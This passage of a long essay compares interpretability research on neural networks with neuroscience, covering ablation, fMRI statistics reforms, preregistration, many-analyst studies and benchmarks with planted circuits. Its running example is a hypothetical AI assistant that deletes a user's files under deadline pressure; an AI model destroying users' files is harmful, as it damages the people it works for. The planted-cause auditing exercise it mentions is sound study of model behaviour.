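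That seems reasonable, but the engineer's "deadline" feature might correspond to three narrower features in a larger dictionary, for legal deadlines, delivery dates and impatient customers. If only the third is active before deletions, her explanation was wrong in a way that the smaller dictionary couldn't show.

### Identical copies that don't heal

A researcher can remove exactly one component from a network, compare the result with the intact model, and put the component back. Others can repeat the experiment on an exact copy. A stroke patient is a single case, and researchers don't choose where the damage occurs and often have no test results from before it. Network researchers can also keep studying the same neuron. Olah says he and his collaborators all know a particular neuron in InceptionV1 as a car detector. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron soon loses access to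 it, because electrodes have to come out and animals die.

Copies of a network remove errors from imprecise damage and from comparing different patients. They also make false claims easier to catch, since a sceptic can test the very same neuron. But a thousand copies of one network are still a single individual, so an engineer who runs a thousand conversations on copies of her assistant learns only about that assistant. This is enough for her investigation, but not for a paper about language models in general.

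Brains also reorganise after damage, so a patient tested a year after a stroke may have relearned some of what he lost. A network can't recover slowly in this way, because its weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further, but its later layers can still compensate immediately, as McGrath and colleagues measured. According to Hu and colleagues, the amount of compensation varies from input to input, so a researcher can't measure it once and subtract it from all her results.

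Neuroscientists can study compensation directly. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity recovered soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan alone and restore the other.

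The same design works in a network. Let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the changes in the output after removing each of two components, and $\Delta_{AB}$ the change after removing both. The interaction is

$$I = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

In McGrath and colleagues' toy model of a component with a backup, removing either one alone leaves the output at $u$, but removing both lowers it to 0, so the interaction is $-u$.

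### Known wiring

A connectome, a map of all the connections in a brain, would not by itself show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. Interpretability researchers have a network's connections and also their weights, which give both. Olah argues that this is in principle enough to work out what a network does, and researchers have partly done so for the curve detectors.

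Image classifiers have far fewer distinct neurons than their size suggests, because they apply the same neuron at every position in a picture. Olah puts the number of distinct neurons in InceptionV1's early layers at about 1,000, compared with 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex. Researchers can study a thousand neurons one at a time. Language models also reuse their neurons at every position in a text, but even GPT-2 Small has 36,864 of them, and studying a family of ten curve detectors in an image classifier took months.

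Knowing the architecture rules out some false explanations in advance. Within a single pass through a transformer, for example, layer 5 can't affect layer 3. But the architecture doesn't reveal what the network has learned. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the architecture to the machine that runs it. A compiled program is a long series of basic instructions, usually without the names and comments that would explain their purpose. Someone who has the whole program and a manual for the machine still has to do most of the work of understanding the program.

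### Inputs made to order and repeated training

Few subjects can mean weak statistics, and fresh inputs largely solve this problem for networks. A researcher can also design the inputs. Olah considers it one of the hardest problems in his field to tell whether a neuron detects a dog's head or only an ear, an eye or a certain parting in the fur. His preferred tool is feature visualisation, which starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to activate the neuron more strongly:

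$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\right]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation for image $x$, $R(x)$ penalizes unnatural images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Olah reasons that if a complete dog's head appears, the neuron must detect whole heads, because everything in the picture is there to increase the activation.

Olah acknowledges that the penalty complicates this, because it also affects what appears. Hu and colleagues are more sceptical, and include feature visualisation among the methods whose compelling results may have little to do with the computation they are meant to explain. Feature visualisation is also harder to use on language models, because a researcher can't gradually turn one word into another.

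Researchers can also control what a network is trained on. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes a study by Katharina Dobs and colleagues, who wanted to know why the human brain has areas that respond especially to faces. They trained a network to recognise 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some units impaired its recognition of faces or of objects, but not both, although nothing besides the celebrity training had singled out faces. They then trained a network on foods, expecting no specialisation because nobody had found any in the brain. Separate units for food developed anyway, and other teams have since found areas of the human brain that specialise in food.

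Dobs and colleagues concluded that the brain must learn its specialised face recognition from experience. Their experiment shows only that experience can produce such specialisation in a network, since a brain could develop it in another way. But the equivalent experiment on children would have been unethical.

Researchers can retrain a network from different random starting weights to see which parts of an explanation were accidents of one training run. Hu and colleagues report that the algorithm a circuit carries out often stays fairly consistent across training and model size, even when the components that carry it out change. A claim about a particular attention head may therefore apply to only one model. Retraining is practical only for small models, because a company can't retrain a large assistant twenty times to check whether the effect of deleting a component was a fluke.

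### Why locating a part doesn't explain it

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, agree that networks are more accessible than brains. They consider this the only difference in principle between interpretability and cognitive neuroscience, which share goals, concepts and methods. Both fields should therefore face the same problems in deciding what counts as an explanation, and cognitive neuroscientists have worked on these problems for longer.

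Vilas and colleagues mainly complain that many interpretability studies find a component that affects a behaviour without saying what operation it performs. Brain researchers knew for a long time which circuits were involved in processing speech, but according to Vilas and colleagues, they understood the parts better only after someone had proposed the steps of a computation to look for. Mapping projects such as the Human Connectome Project also disappointed people who had expected enough detail to produce explanations.

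Vilas and colleagues recommend explaining a behaviour at four levels, and use the recall of facts as their example:

1. The problem: given a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", return the missing item, Paris.
2. The algorithm: raise the scores of items associated with the subject, with the relation and with the two together, then choose the highest total.
3. The basic operations: a memory in which a pattern called a key triggers a stored value.
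4. The implementation: the layers and weights that hold the keys and values.

In a simplified example with invented scores, "France" might add 3 points each to "Paris" and "wine", and "capital" might add 2 points each to "Paris" and "Rome", giving "Paris" the highest total, 5. This proposal makes predictions that could turn out false. For instance, some keys should respond to "France", and their values should raise the scores of French things in general, including wrong answers such as "wine". A researcher who knows only that a layer matters for recalling facts has no such prediction to test.

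It isn't clear how much the framework would help in practice. Vilas and colleagues offer no experiment showing that it leads researchers to more faithful explanations. Researchers may also propose the wrong algorithm at the start. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. People might add with carries, but the model had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Vilas and colleagues would respond that proposals have to change as evidence comes in from the other levels, which is why they recommend working in both directions.

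### The argument from complete access

Jonas and Kording's simulated chip had nearly all the advantages that Olah lists for studying neural networks rather than brains, and the simulator produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. The analyses still produced false accounts, such as the "Donkey Kong transistors".

Having a complete wiring diagram didn't help much either. Jonas and Kording used an algorithm to sort the transistors in part of the chip into types by their connections. It found several plausible groups, including transistors that store data and others that mostly invert signals. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups fell far short of explaining how it processes instructions.

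The chip study is a strong objection to the hope that better access to networks will prevent these errors. The recordings from the chip were perfect, so they can't have caused the mistakes. The false conclusions came from the premises that connected the measurements to claims about function, and measuring a network better doesn't strengthen those premises. Access therefore helps most with the kind of error in the dead salmon study, and least with inferring a part's job from its activity or from the effects of removing it.

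A possible reply is that Jonas and Kording were testing what they call the "naïve use" of these methods. They had complete access to the chip, but mostly used that access to collect more of the data that a neuroscientist would collect. They mention that it might be possible to run simpler, custom code on the chip, but they did not try this because nobody can do the equivalent with an animal.

Such code could have been very informative. A program that loads one byte and adds another takes four clock cycles on this chip. The simulator runs 1,000 cycles a second, so it could work through all 65,536 pairs of bytes in under five minutes. The recordings would show some wires changing exactly when the lower digits overflow, as a carry wire does. An experimenter could then force one of those wires to the wrong value and predict which sums would come out wrong, and by how much.

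I think this reply refutes the claim that access is useless, but it also implies that access isn't enough, because the experimenter still needs the right hypothesis first. Jonas and Kording say that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could propose it, but that the set of possible models of the brain is unbelievably large.

With a network, unlike the chip, researchers can also calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in every activation at once, as Guo and colleagues did to predict the effects of ablations.

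Interpretability researchers may not make full use of their access to networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on mathematical principles. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns of cherry-picked results and stories that people impose on the model. The study of curve detectors made fuller use of this access, with drawn stimuli, hand-set weights and blind labelling, but it covered only ten neurons.

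The argument also has consequences for neuroscience. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, ccli (2026) recounts a keynote Olah gave at a neuroscience conference that year. Olah said that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand brains either. The audience applauded a hostile question, but ccli, a neuroscientist, agreed with his point. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what the two fields borrow from each other, likewise argues that the failures of neuroscience's tools in networks should worry neuroscientists.

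### What is worse in networks

Experiments on networks are fast, which makes it easier to find a convincing false result. A researcher who patches activations can choose how to corrupt the input and how to score the output, and Hu and colleagues note that the results can vary with both choices. With three kinds of corruption, two scores, 32 layers and four positions in the text, she has 768 versions of the experiment and could run them all overnight. A neuroscientist who had to scan another twenty people for each version would try very few. A statistical correction that counts only the components tested doesn't account for these extra choices.

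Researchers can't avoid this problem by testing every combination of components. The Transmitter cites theoretical results showing that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially with the number of neurons. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Real networks may be much easier than the worst case. Even so, researchers can test far too few combinations to rule out every alternative, though enough to come across a misleading one.

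Interventions can also put a network into states it never reaches by itself. This happens in brains too, as the silenced songbirds showed, but a neuron's firing rate is limited, whereas a researcher can set an activation to any number. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of its assistant Claude in which it had greatly amplified activity related to the Golden Gate Bridge. ccli recalls that this version brought every conversation back to the bridge. This shows that the amplified activity can control the output, but it reveals much less about what the same activity does at its usual strength.

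A patch can put a network into a state it never normally enters, and this can be hard to recognise. Suppose two neurons take values between 0 and 1 and are always equal in normal use. A patch that sets one to 1 and the other to 0 leaves each within its normal range, so a researcher who checks the neurons separately will see nothing unusual. But the rest of the network has never received that combination, so its response may not show what either neuron normally does.

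Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that brains, like networks, have units with several unrelated functions, so the difference may be one of degree. Such units still cause particular trouble in a language model, because it deals with almost every subject that people write about. A neuron that responds to deadlines might also respond to recipes and to a type of bracket. If the engineer ablates it and the deletions stop, she can't tell which of the three responses mattered.

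Finally, language models write so much like people that it is easy to attribute human motives to them, even when they work differently. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Asking how a person recognises a fish would not have revealed this. To find such strategies, Williams and colleagues recommend studying behaviour more closely by mapping unusual cases and the pattern of a model's failures. In the engineer's case, that could mean testing whether the assistant also deletes files when nobody is in a hurry but the folder is called "temp".

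## The safeguards neuroscience adopted and how well they worked

Neuroscientists have tried several remedies for these errors. Other researchers have since counted how many laboratories adopted these remedies and, in a few cases, tested whether they worked. Anyone considering them for interpretability can start from those results.

### Correcting for multiple tests

In their paper on the dead salmon, Bennett and colleagues surveyed how many of the fMRI studies in five journals in 2008 had corrected for the number of tests. They did the same for one poster session at a conference.

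| Where the results appeared | Studies that corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Human Brain Mapping* | 43 of 57 | 75% |
| *NeuroImage* | 193 of 260 | 74% |
| *Cerebral Cortex* | 54 of 80 | 68% |
| *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* | 42 of 68 | 62% |
| *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* | 15 of 25 | 60% |
| Conference posters | 9 of 42 | 21% |

Across the five journals, 347 of 490 studies (71%) used a correction. The others could easily have done so, because every major software package offered one. Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers who skipped the correction didn't want to risk losing their results. They also complained that some researchers corrected one comparison in a study and not another, depending on how each turned out.

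Uncorrected results seem to have become much rarer since then. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) covers 388 papers from 2017, of which only 17 had uncorrected main results. It also cites three earlier surveys, which appear here with the 2008 figures.

| Papers surveyed | Published | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| 241 from a general search | 2007–2012 | 41% |
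| 490 from five journals | 2008 | 29% |
| 100 from six leading journals | 2010–2011 | 19% |
| 814 from seven leading journals | 2010–2011 | 6% |
| 388 from a general search | 2017 | 4% |

The fall from 41% to 4% is the fairest comparison, since both samples came from general searches of the same database, but its exact size is uncertain. Two surveys of leading journals covered the same two years, yet their results differ by a factor of three, so the results depend heavily on which papers a survey includes. Yeung also recorded only the strictest threshold in each paper's main analyses, which makes papers that used several thresholds look stricter than they were.

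Some researchers still avoided correction. In 2009, Lieberman and Cunningham published an article recommending a threshold of p < 0.005 with at least 10 or 20 adjacent voxels. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which the ten-voxel version of this rule produced "activity" from pure noise almost every time. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* examined 225 such papers and found that 152 used the article to justify their threshold. Of those, only 30 followed its recommendation exactly, 44 used a proper correction, and 78 used other uncorrected rules.

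### What the salmon changed

Most published studies already used correction the year before the salmon poster appeared, which is a reason not to credit the poster with the rise in corrected results. Bennett and colleagues wrote that researchers had recognised the need for correction since the early days of PET, an older scanning method, and cited a 1992 paper.

Science News' *Trawling the brain* reported on the salmon study in 2009, alongside the critique by Vul and colleagues and a survey by Kriegeskorte and colleagues. The survey found some form of circular analysis in 42% of the fMRI papers in five prominent journals in 2008. The article also describes a study in which Bradley Schlaggar and colleagues found 13 brain regions that differed between men and women during a language task. When they shuffled the men and women into random groups, 14 regions differed.

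No survey seems to have asked researchers why they started correcting for multiple comparisons. Many of the papers published in 2010 must have used scans and analyses from before the salmon poster, so the poster probably sped up a change that had already begun. It also made the argument for correction easier to remember. In 2016, the statistician Thomas Nichols said in Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump, Is the Science of fMRI Learning from Its Mistakes?* that colleagues now took his criticism of fMRI methods seriously, but would have dismissed it as carping five years earlier.

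The false activity in the salmon scan vanished after correction, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that any standard correction would work.

### A correction that let too much through

The most common correction, used by 270 of the 388 papers in Yeung's sample, tests clusters of voxels instead of single ones. The researcher first applies a cluster-defining threshold, such as p < 0.01, to every voxel. The software then estimates how large a cluster of adjacent voxels that pass the threshold must be for chance to produce one that large anywhere in the brain in only 5% of studies. This approach detects weak, widespread activity better than testing each voxel separately.

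Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested whether the false-positive rate was really 5%. They took resting scans of 499 healthy people and analysed them as if each person had been doing a task, for example in alternating ten-second blocks. Since nobody had done the task, any significant result was a false positive. They ran about 3 million analyses on randomly drawn groups, using the three most common software packages.

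Tests of single voxels were, if anything, too strict. Cluster tests were far too lenient when the cluster-defining threshold was 0.01, and under some settings half of the analyses or more produced false positives. At a threshold of 0.001, the false-positive rate was much lower, though usually still above the intended 5%. Permutation tests, which derive their threshold by shuffling the data, mostly achieved the intended rate.

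The cluster tests failed mainly because of an assumption about noise. They assumed that the correlation between two points in the brain falls with the distance $d$ between them as

$$\rho(d) = e^{-d^2/2s^2}$$

The assumed correlation is 0.14 at 10 mm and 0.0003 at 20 mm when $s = 5$ mm, the value used for a reference curve in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015). In real scans the correlation fell much more slowly, so large clusters arose by chance more often than the theory predicted. Such clusters can form under a lenient first threshold, but a strict one leaves small clusters, for which the assumption does less harm.

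The 2015 paper also tested the rule of thumb that many researchers used in place of a correction, p < 0.001 with a cluster of at least 80 cubic millimetres. In random comparisons of two groups of ten people, all but one of the software tools produced at least one false cluster 50 to 90% of the time. The salmon's larger cluster, at 81 cubic millimetres, would just have qualified. The 2015 comparisons were between groups, so the problem wasn't confined to scans of a single subject.

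#### How many papers were affected

*Cluster failure* originally claimed that its results questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, which was roughly the entire literature. Newspapers repeated the number. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols said he regretted it and worked out a rough replacement:

$$40{,}000 \times 0.80 \times 0.59 \times 0.79 \times 0.24 \approx 3{,}600$$

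The factors are the shares of papers that contained original data, corrected for multiple tests, used clusters, and set the cluster-defining threshold at 0.01 or higher. The journal at first refused to print a correction because it considered the claim a matter of interpretation, but it later agreed to. In 2018 the same researchers put the number at about 2,500 papers out of 23,000.

None of these figures is a count of wrong papers, because a strong effect would survive a better test. According to BrainFacts' *Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable*, the highest error rates came from settings that few studies use, and 10 to 20% was more typical for a common type of analysis that looks for activity in a single group. Nichols also estimated that about 13,000 papers used no correction at all, and Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, recommend being most sceptical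 of those.

#### The objections

Scott Slotnick objected that a resting brain is not idle, so the "false" clusters might be real activity. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017) seem to have answered this objection in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data for estimating false positive rates*. They argued that the same background activity continues during tasks, where a method must handle it as noise. They had also split people doing the same task into random groups and found the same error rates.

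Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping using random field theory*, accepted that cluster tests are invalid at a lenient first threshold, but said this was well known and that the tests fail only at such thresholds. Specialists may have known this, but FSL, one of the three packages, had a lenient default of 0.01, and users followed the defaults. The table compares counts from 2010–2011 on the NISOx blog with Yeung's figures for 2017.

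| Software | Default threshold | Used 0.001 or stricter, 2010–2011 | Used 0.001 or stricter, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.001 | 74% | 71% |
| AFNI | none | 26% | 38% |
| FSL | 0.01 | 21% | 23% |

The papers Yeung surveyed appeared within about a year of *Cluster failure*, and many of their analyses must have been done before it came out, so the survey is an early check. Researchers were also getting mixed advice. In its 2016 guidelines, one journal asked for a threshold of 0.001 or a permutation test, while another journal allowed more lenient thresholds in studies that didn't need to locate activity precisely.

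Permutation tests also gave too many false positives when testing a single group in scans from Oulu, Finland. Eklund and colleagues traced this to artefacts, including signals near a large vein that happened to match the pretend task in many people. Two-sided tests brought the rate back to 5%, but only after software trained on Oulu scans had removed the artefacts. Comparisons between two groups were unaffected, because an artefact present in both cancels out.

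### Reporting and sharing

In 2016 a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping, known as COBIDAS, published recommendations on what an imaging paper should report. In Yeung's sample from the following year, 21 of the 270 cluster studies still didn't give their cluster-defining threshold, so readers couldn't judge it. Reporting standards make errors easier to find, but only for readers who know what to look for, such as the threshold of 0.01 that many papers had openly stated.

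Nichols also wanted researchers to share their full statistical maps. He complained that for 25 years imaging papers had shown only pictures and tables of peaks, so nobody could apply a better threshold later. Researchers can now deposit maps in NeuroVault and scans in OpenNeuro, and they have a common standard, BIDS, for organising the files. *Cluster failure* depended on scans that other laboratories had shared.

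Pooling shared data creates a new problem because laboratories process their scans differently. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) ran 24 typical pipelines on scans from the same 1,080 people so that others can study how the results differ. If every laboratory used the same pipeline, those differences would disappear, but they would all share its mistakes, as FSL's users did.

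### Preregistration

A researcher who preregisters a study publishes her hypotheses and planned analysis before she sees the results, so she isn't tempted to adjust a threshold until an effect appears. Yeung found papers with odd thresholds, such as 0.0125 and 0.004, and remarked that readers might suspect they had been chosen this way. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

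That promise matters because journals and researchers prefer positive results. *Potential Reporting Bias in Neuroimaging Studies of Sex Differences* looked at 179 studies. Larger studies should detect more real differences, but studies with more than 32 people reported differences at a median of four brain locations, compared with five in the smaller studies. The small studies may have reported chance findings, or gone unpublished when they found nothing.

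*Reproducible brain PET data analysis* cites a 2022 survey of 283 fMRI researchers, of whom 57.6% had preregistered a study and 14.1% had written a registered report. People who care about preregistration may have been more likely to respond. Only 55% of those who had preregistered said they would do so for their next study. Still, *Shedding light on functional near-infrared spectroscopy and open science practices* found that public preregistrations were rising relative to publications for fMRI and two other methods of measuring brain activity. These figures measure uptake, and a different kind of study would be needed to test whether preregistered imaging results hold up better.

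### Larger samples

Small studies miss real effects. Button and colleagues argued in 2013 that they also make published findings less trustworthy. If a share $\pi$ of the hypotheses under test are true, and a study has probability $w$ of detecting a true one (its power), the share of significant results that are true is

$$\frac{w\pi}{w\pi + 0.05(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 20 out of 100 hypotheses are true. With 80% power, researchers will find 16 of them, along with four false positives. With 20% power, they will find only four and still have four false positives, so half of their discoveries will be wrong even though they corrected properly.

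Samples have grown slowly, from a median of 28.5 people in an earlier estimate for 2015 to 33 in Yeung's survey. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) argued in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* that such samples are far too small for studies linking differences in people's brains to differences in, for example, their cognitive ability. By a standard calculation, detecting a true correlation of 0.1 with 80% power takes about 780 people for a single test, and about 3,400 after a Bonferroni correction for 100,000 voxels. With 33 people, a correlation must reach 0.34 to be significant even without that correction.

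Other researchers thought the demand for thousands of participants was too sweeping. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, pointed out that a model can combine signals from many regions into one prediction, instead of testing each voxel separately. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, emphasised study design. The dispute is about studies of differences between people. Researchers who compare two tasks in the same people often need far fewer participants.

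A large sample does nothing about a biased method. If a confound produces a small correlation, 3,400 people will make it highly significant.

### Many teams with the same data

*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes an experiment on researchers that Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published in 2020. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people who had been making risky decisions. Each team analysed the scans in its own way and answered nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether activity in a certain region was significantly related to a certain feature of the task.

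The teams largely agreed on four questions. On one, 84% reported a significant result, and on the other three only about 6% did. On the remaining five questions, between 21% and 37% of the teams reported a significant result. If 30% of teams report one, two teams picked at random will contradict each other more than 40% of the time, and a journal that received only one of their papers couldn't tell that the other team had reached the opposite conclusion.

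Yes-or-no answers exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 are nearly the same but can give opposite answers. No one knew the right answers either, so the experiment could measure disagreement but not error. In *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging*, teams analysed simulated scans with fewer choices, and their results still varied with the analysis. *One data set, many analysts* (Kummerfeld and Jones, 2023) attributes part of the variation in such studies to three avoidable pitfalls.

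Collecting the data separately adds more variation. *How strong is the rhythm of perception?* reports that several teams repeated a hearing experiment under a registered plan. The teams with the strongest and weakest effects differed so much that, working alone, they might have reached opposite conclusions. The paper acknowledges that comparing the two extremes exaggerates the contrast, but a journal reader normally sees only one team's result and can't tell whether it is extreme.

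### What interpretability researchers have taken up

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that interpretability follow the example of psychology and econometrics. Psychology adopted preregistration and larger samples after many of its findings failed to replicate, and econometrics developed ways to test how much a causal conclusion depends on its assumptions. By 2026, interpretability researchers had adopted some of these practices, but unevenly.

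Independent checks are probably the most advanced safeguard. Shi and colleagues ran new tests on published circuits, and Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the results behind a benchmark and found a different explanation for them. Both teams could do this because the models were public. Outsiders usually can't repeat experiments that a company publishes on its own commercial model.

Reporting is weaker, judging by Lin and Liu's small audit of how papers state their causal assumptions. Nobody appears to have counted how many interpretability studies are preregistered. Preregistration would also prove less in interpretability than in brain imaging. A neuroscientist who registers a plan before scanning anyone can't have seen the results, but an interpretability researcher can download GPT-2 Small and try an experiment in an afternoon before registering a prediction. To make the registration credible,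 the researcher could have a colleague write the test inputs and withhold them until the plan is registered, or commit to testing a model that hasn't been released yet.

#### Uncertainty estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate and report its uncertainty. According to its review, small changes to the experimental set-up can alter which circuit a search finds, but a paper that presents only one circuit diagram hides this.

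The engineer with the deleted files could resample her prompts 100 times and search for a circuit each time. If one attention head appears in 97 of the circuits and the supposed deadline head in 41, she should report both counts. She could then repeat the search with a different kind of ablation, because resampling the prompts doesn't test whether the result depends on the kind she chose.

Stable results can be misleading. If either $A$ or $B$ is enough to produce a system's output, a search that always tries $A$ first and stops when it finds a working circuit will return $A$ in 100 out of 100 repetitions. This consistency makes the estimate look certain, even though it omits $B$, which is half of the mechanism.

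#### Several teams on one model

A many-analyst study of a language model would be cheap. An organiser could send 20 teams the same model, the same transcripts of deletions, and questions such as "Does any component that represents deadlines contribute to the deletions?" If the teams split evenly, the company would know not to rely on a report from only one. Anthropic had several teams investigate a single model in 2025, but it had planted the cause, so the exercise tested whether they could find it. Disagreement over an ordinary model, with no known answer, would measure how much an explanation depends on who produces it.

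### A replicated result with the wrong interpretation

Even if Jonas and Kording had followed every one of these reforms when they damaged the chip's transistors, the chip would still have seemed to contain transistors specific to Donkey Kong. Preregistering the experiment and sharing the simulator and results would not have changed that finding, and testing every transistor leaves no sampling error. A second laboratory would have got identical counts, because the simulation has no randomness. Seventy teams examining the data would have agreed, since the only question was whether a game's first frame appeared.

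The reforms all help establish that a measurement would replicate, but they don't test claims about what the measured part does. Lieberman and Eisenberger found a real link between pain and the cingulate cortex, but that didn't make their interpretation of it right. Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network has no noise, so patching the misleading direction will change its output in exactly the same way every time.

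Replication can even make such a mistake harder to correct, because people stop questioning a result that has been replicated many times. If the engineer ablates her component in 1,000 new runs and the deletions stop in all of them, she has excellent evidence that the deletions depend on it. But the extra runs don't help her determine whether the component represents haste, a deadline or the word "urgent".

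## Testing methods on systems whose mechanism is known

The engineer also needs to know how often her method identifies the right cause, so someone has to test it on a system they already understand. Jonas and Kording proposed such tests after their own analyses of the chip fell short. Jonas writes in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that they wanted to break a deadlock in which neuroscientists needed the data to judge their algorithms, but had to test the algorithms to judge whether the data would be useful.

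Testing methods against known answers wasn't new. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, calls it a standard part of developing a method, usually done with synthetic data that the researcher has given certain properties. Such data tend to suit the method, whereas the chip's designers had no analysis method in mind. Jonas and Kording wanted test systems that violate a method's assumptions in the same ways a brain does.

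Slides for a talk about the study, titled *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, list what each method would need to succeed. Tuning curves, for example, could work if the researcher ran many programs and compared transistor activity with the instructions. For rhythms and Granger causality, the slide reads "No idea!"

### The chip as a benchmark

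Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, used the chip to test causal discovery, the attempt to infer from recordings alone which parts influence which. The wiring diagram doesn't show the direction of influence, so they found the right answers by perturbing each transistor with a distinct pattern of activity and noting which others changed within the next half-cycle of the clock. In the first stretch of recording, only about 300 of some 36,000 pairs had a causal link.

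With so few links, a method can look good and still be nearly useless. Suppose it flags 90% of the real links and only 5% of the other pairs. It will report 270 real links and 1,785 false ones, so 87% of its discoveries will be wrong. Wang and Kording therefore used two scores. The first is the probability that a method ranks a real link above a pair with no link. The second, average precision, reflects what share of the flagged pairs are real as the threshold for flagging varies. These are the averages for *Donkey Kong*:

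| Method | Ranks a real link higher | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Granger causality | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Transformer trained on known links | 0.97 | 0.48 |

Granger causality did no better than plain correlation. Wang and Kording trained the transformer on pairs from one half of the chip, with the answers supplied, and tested it on the other half. It did about as well on the other two games without further training (average precision 0.44 and 0.49). They also trained it on simulated fMRI data, where it beat the older methods on most simulations but did poorly on three with unfamiliar dynamics.

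Neuroscientists have few known answers about a living brain that a method could learn from. The known answers for the chip cover only which transistors immediately affect which others, so a method could score perfectly on this benchmark without revealing that the chip contains an adder. These effects also change with time. One transistor affected many others at one moment, but only a few or hardly any at two earlier moments.

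### How far the practice spread in neuroscience

Five years after the chip study, Lindsay still found little empirical evidence that the field's common tools work. She proposed testing them on trained artificial networks, which resemble brains more closely than a chip does. Lindsay and Bau argued for this again in 2023 in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*.

Nobody knows the right answer for a trained network either, but Lindsay considers this an advantage. A researcher who knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it and then credit the method. The chip study ran this risk by using six components because that number looked the most interpretable. Testing on familiar systems also favours methods that find the kind of mechanism people already expect. Lindsay suggests that researchers instead use the method to form a hypothesis about the network, then run an experiment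 that could prove it wrong.

This is good practice, but it is a weaker check than comparing the account with a known answer, because a false account can make correct predictions. The engineer's story about haste may be an example.

The practice seems to have spread only modestly in neuroscience, and Kording himself co-wrote the causal-discovery benchmark. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), a survey, lists the chip among its datasets. It also lists a newer set of physical experiments whose causal structure is known, and reports no known tests of any method on them. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, examined the habit of judging a network model of the brain by how closely its responses match recorded neurons, and showed that such similarity scores have limits for identifying the architecture. Ground-truth testing has gone further in interpretability,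 where researchers can build the test system from the same parts as the systems they want to explain.

### Compiled programs and planted circuits

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of its programs computes, at each position in a text, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, a block of neurons marks every "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. A method succeeds if it finds those two parts and what they compute. Shi and colleagues used two compiled networks in this way to check their statistical tests of circuits.

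Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy. Each variable has its own place in the residual stream, so there is no superposition, and most of the weights are zero. A method that just picked out the nonzero weights would do well on these networks but be useless on a trained model.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made the test more realistic by training networks to contain a chosen circuit. They assigned each step of a program to a particular attention head or block of neurons, then trained the network to minimise

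$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + L_{\text{circuit}} + w\,L_{\text{rest}}$$

The first term penalises wrong answers. The second applies when an assigned part is patched with its value from another input, and penalises the network if its output differs from what the program would give after the same change. The third penalises any change in the output when a part outside the circuit is patched. Without the third term, unassigned parts did some of the computation, so the planted circuit was no longer the true one.

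Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the collection's 86 networks, checking each method's answer against the list of connections in the planted circuit. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, beat three of the other methods and did about as well as the fourth, attribution patching with integrated gradients. That method estimates the effect of patching each connection from the output's sensitivity to small changes (its gradients), measured at several points between two inputs. Earlier comparisons had relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, and had not clearly separated ACDC from one of the three methods it beat here.

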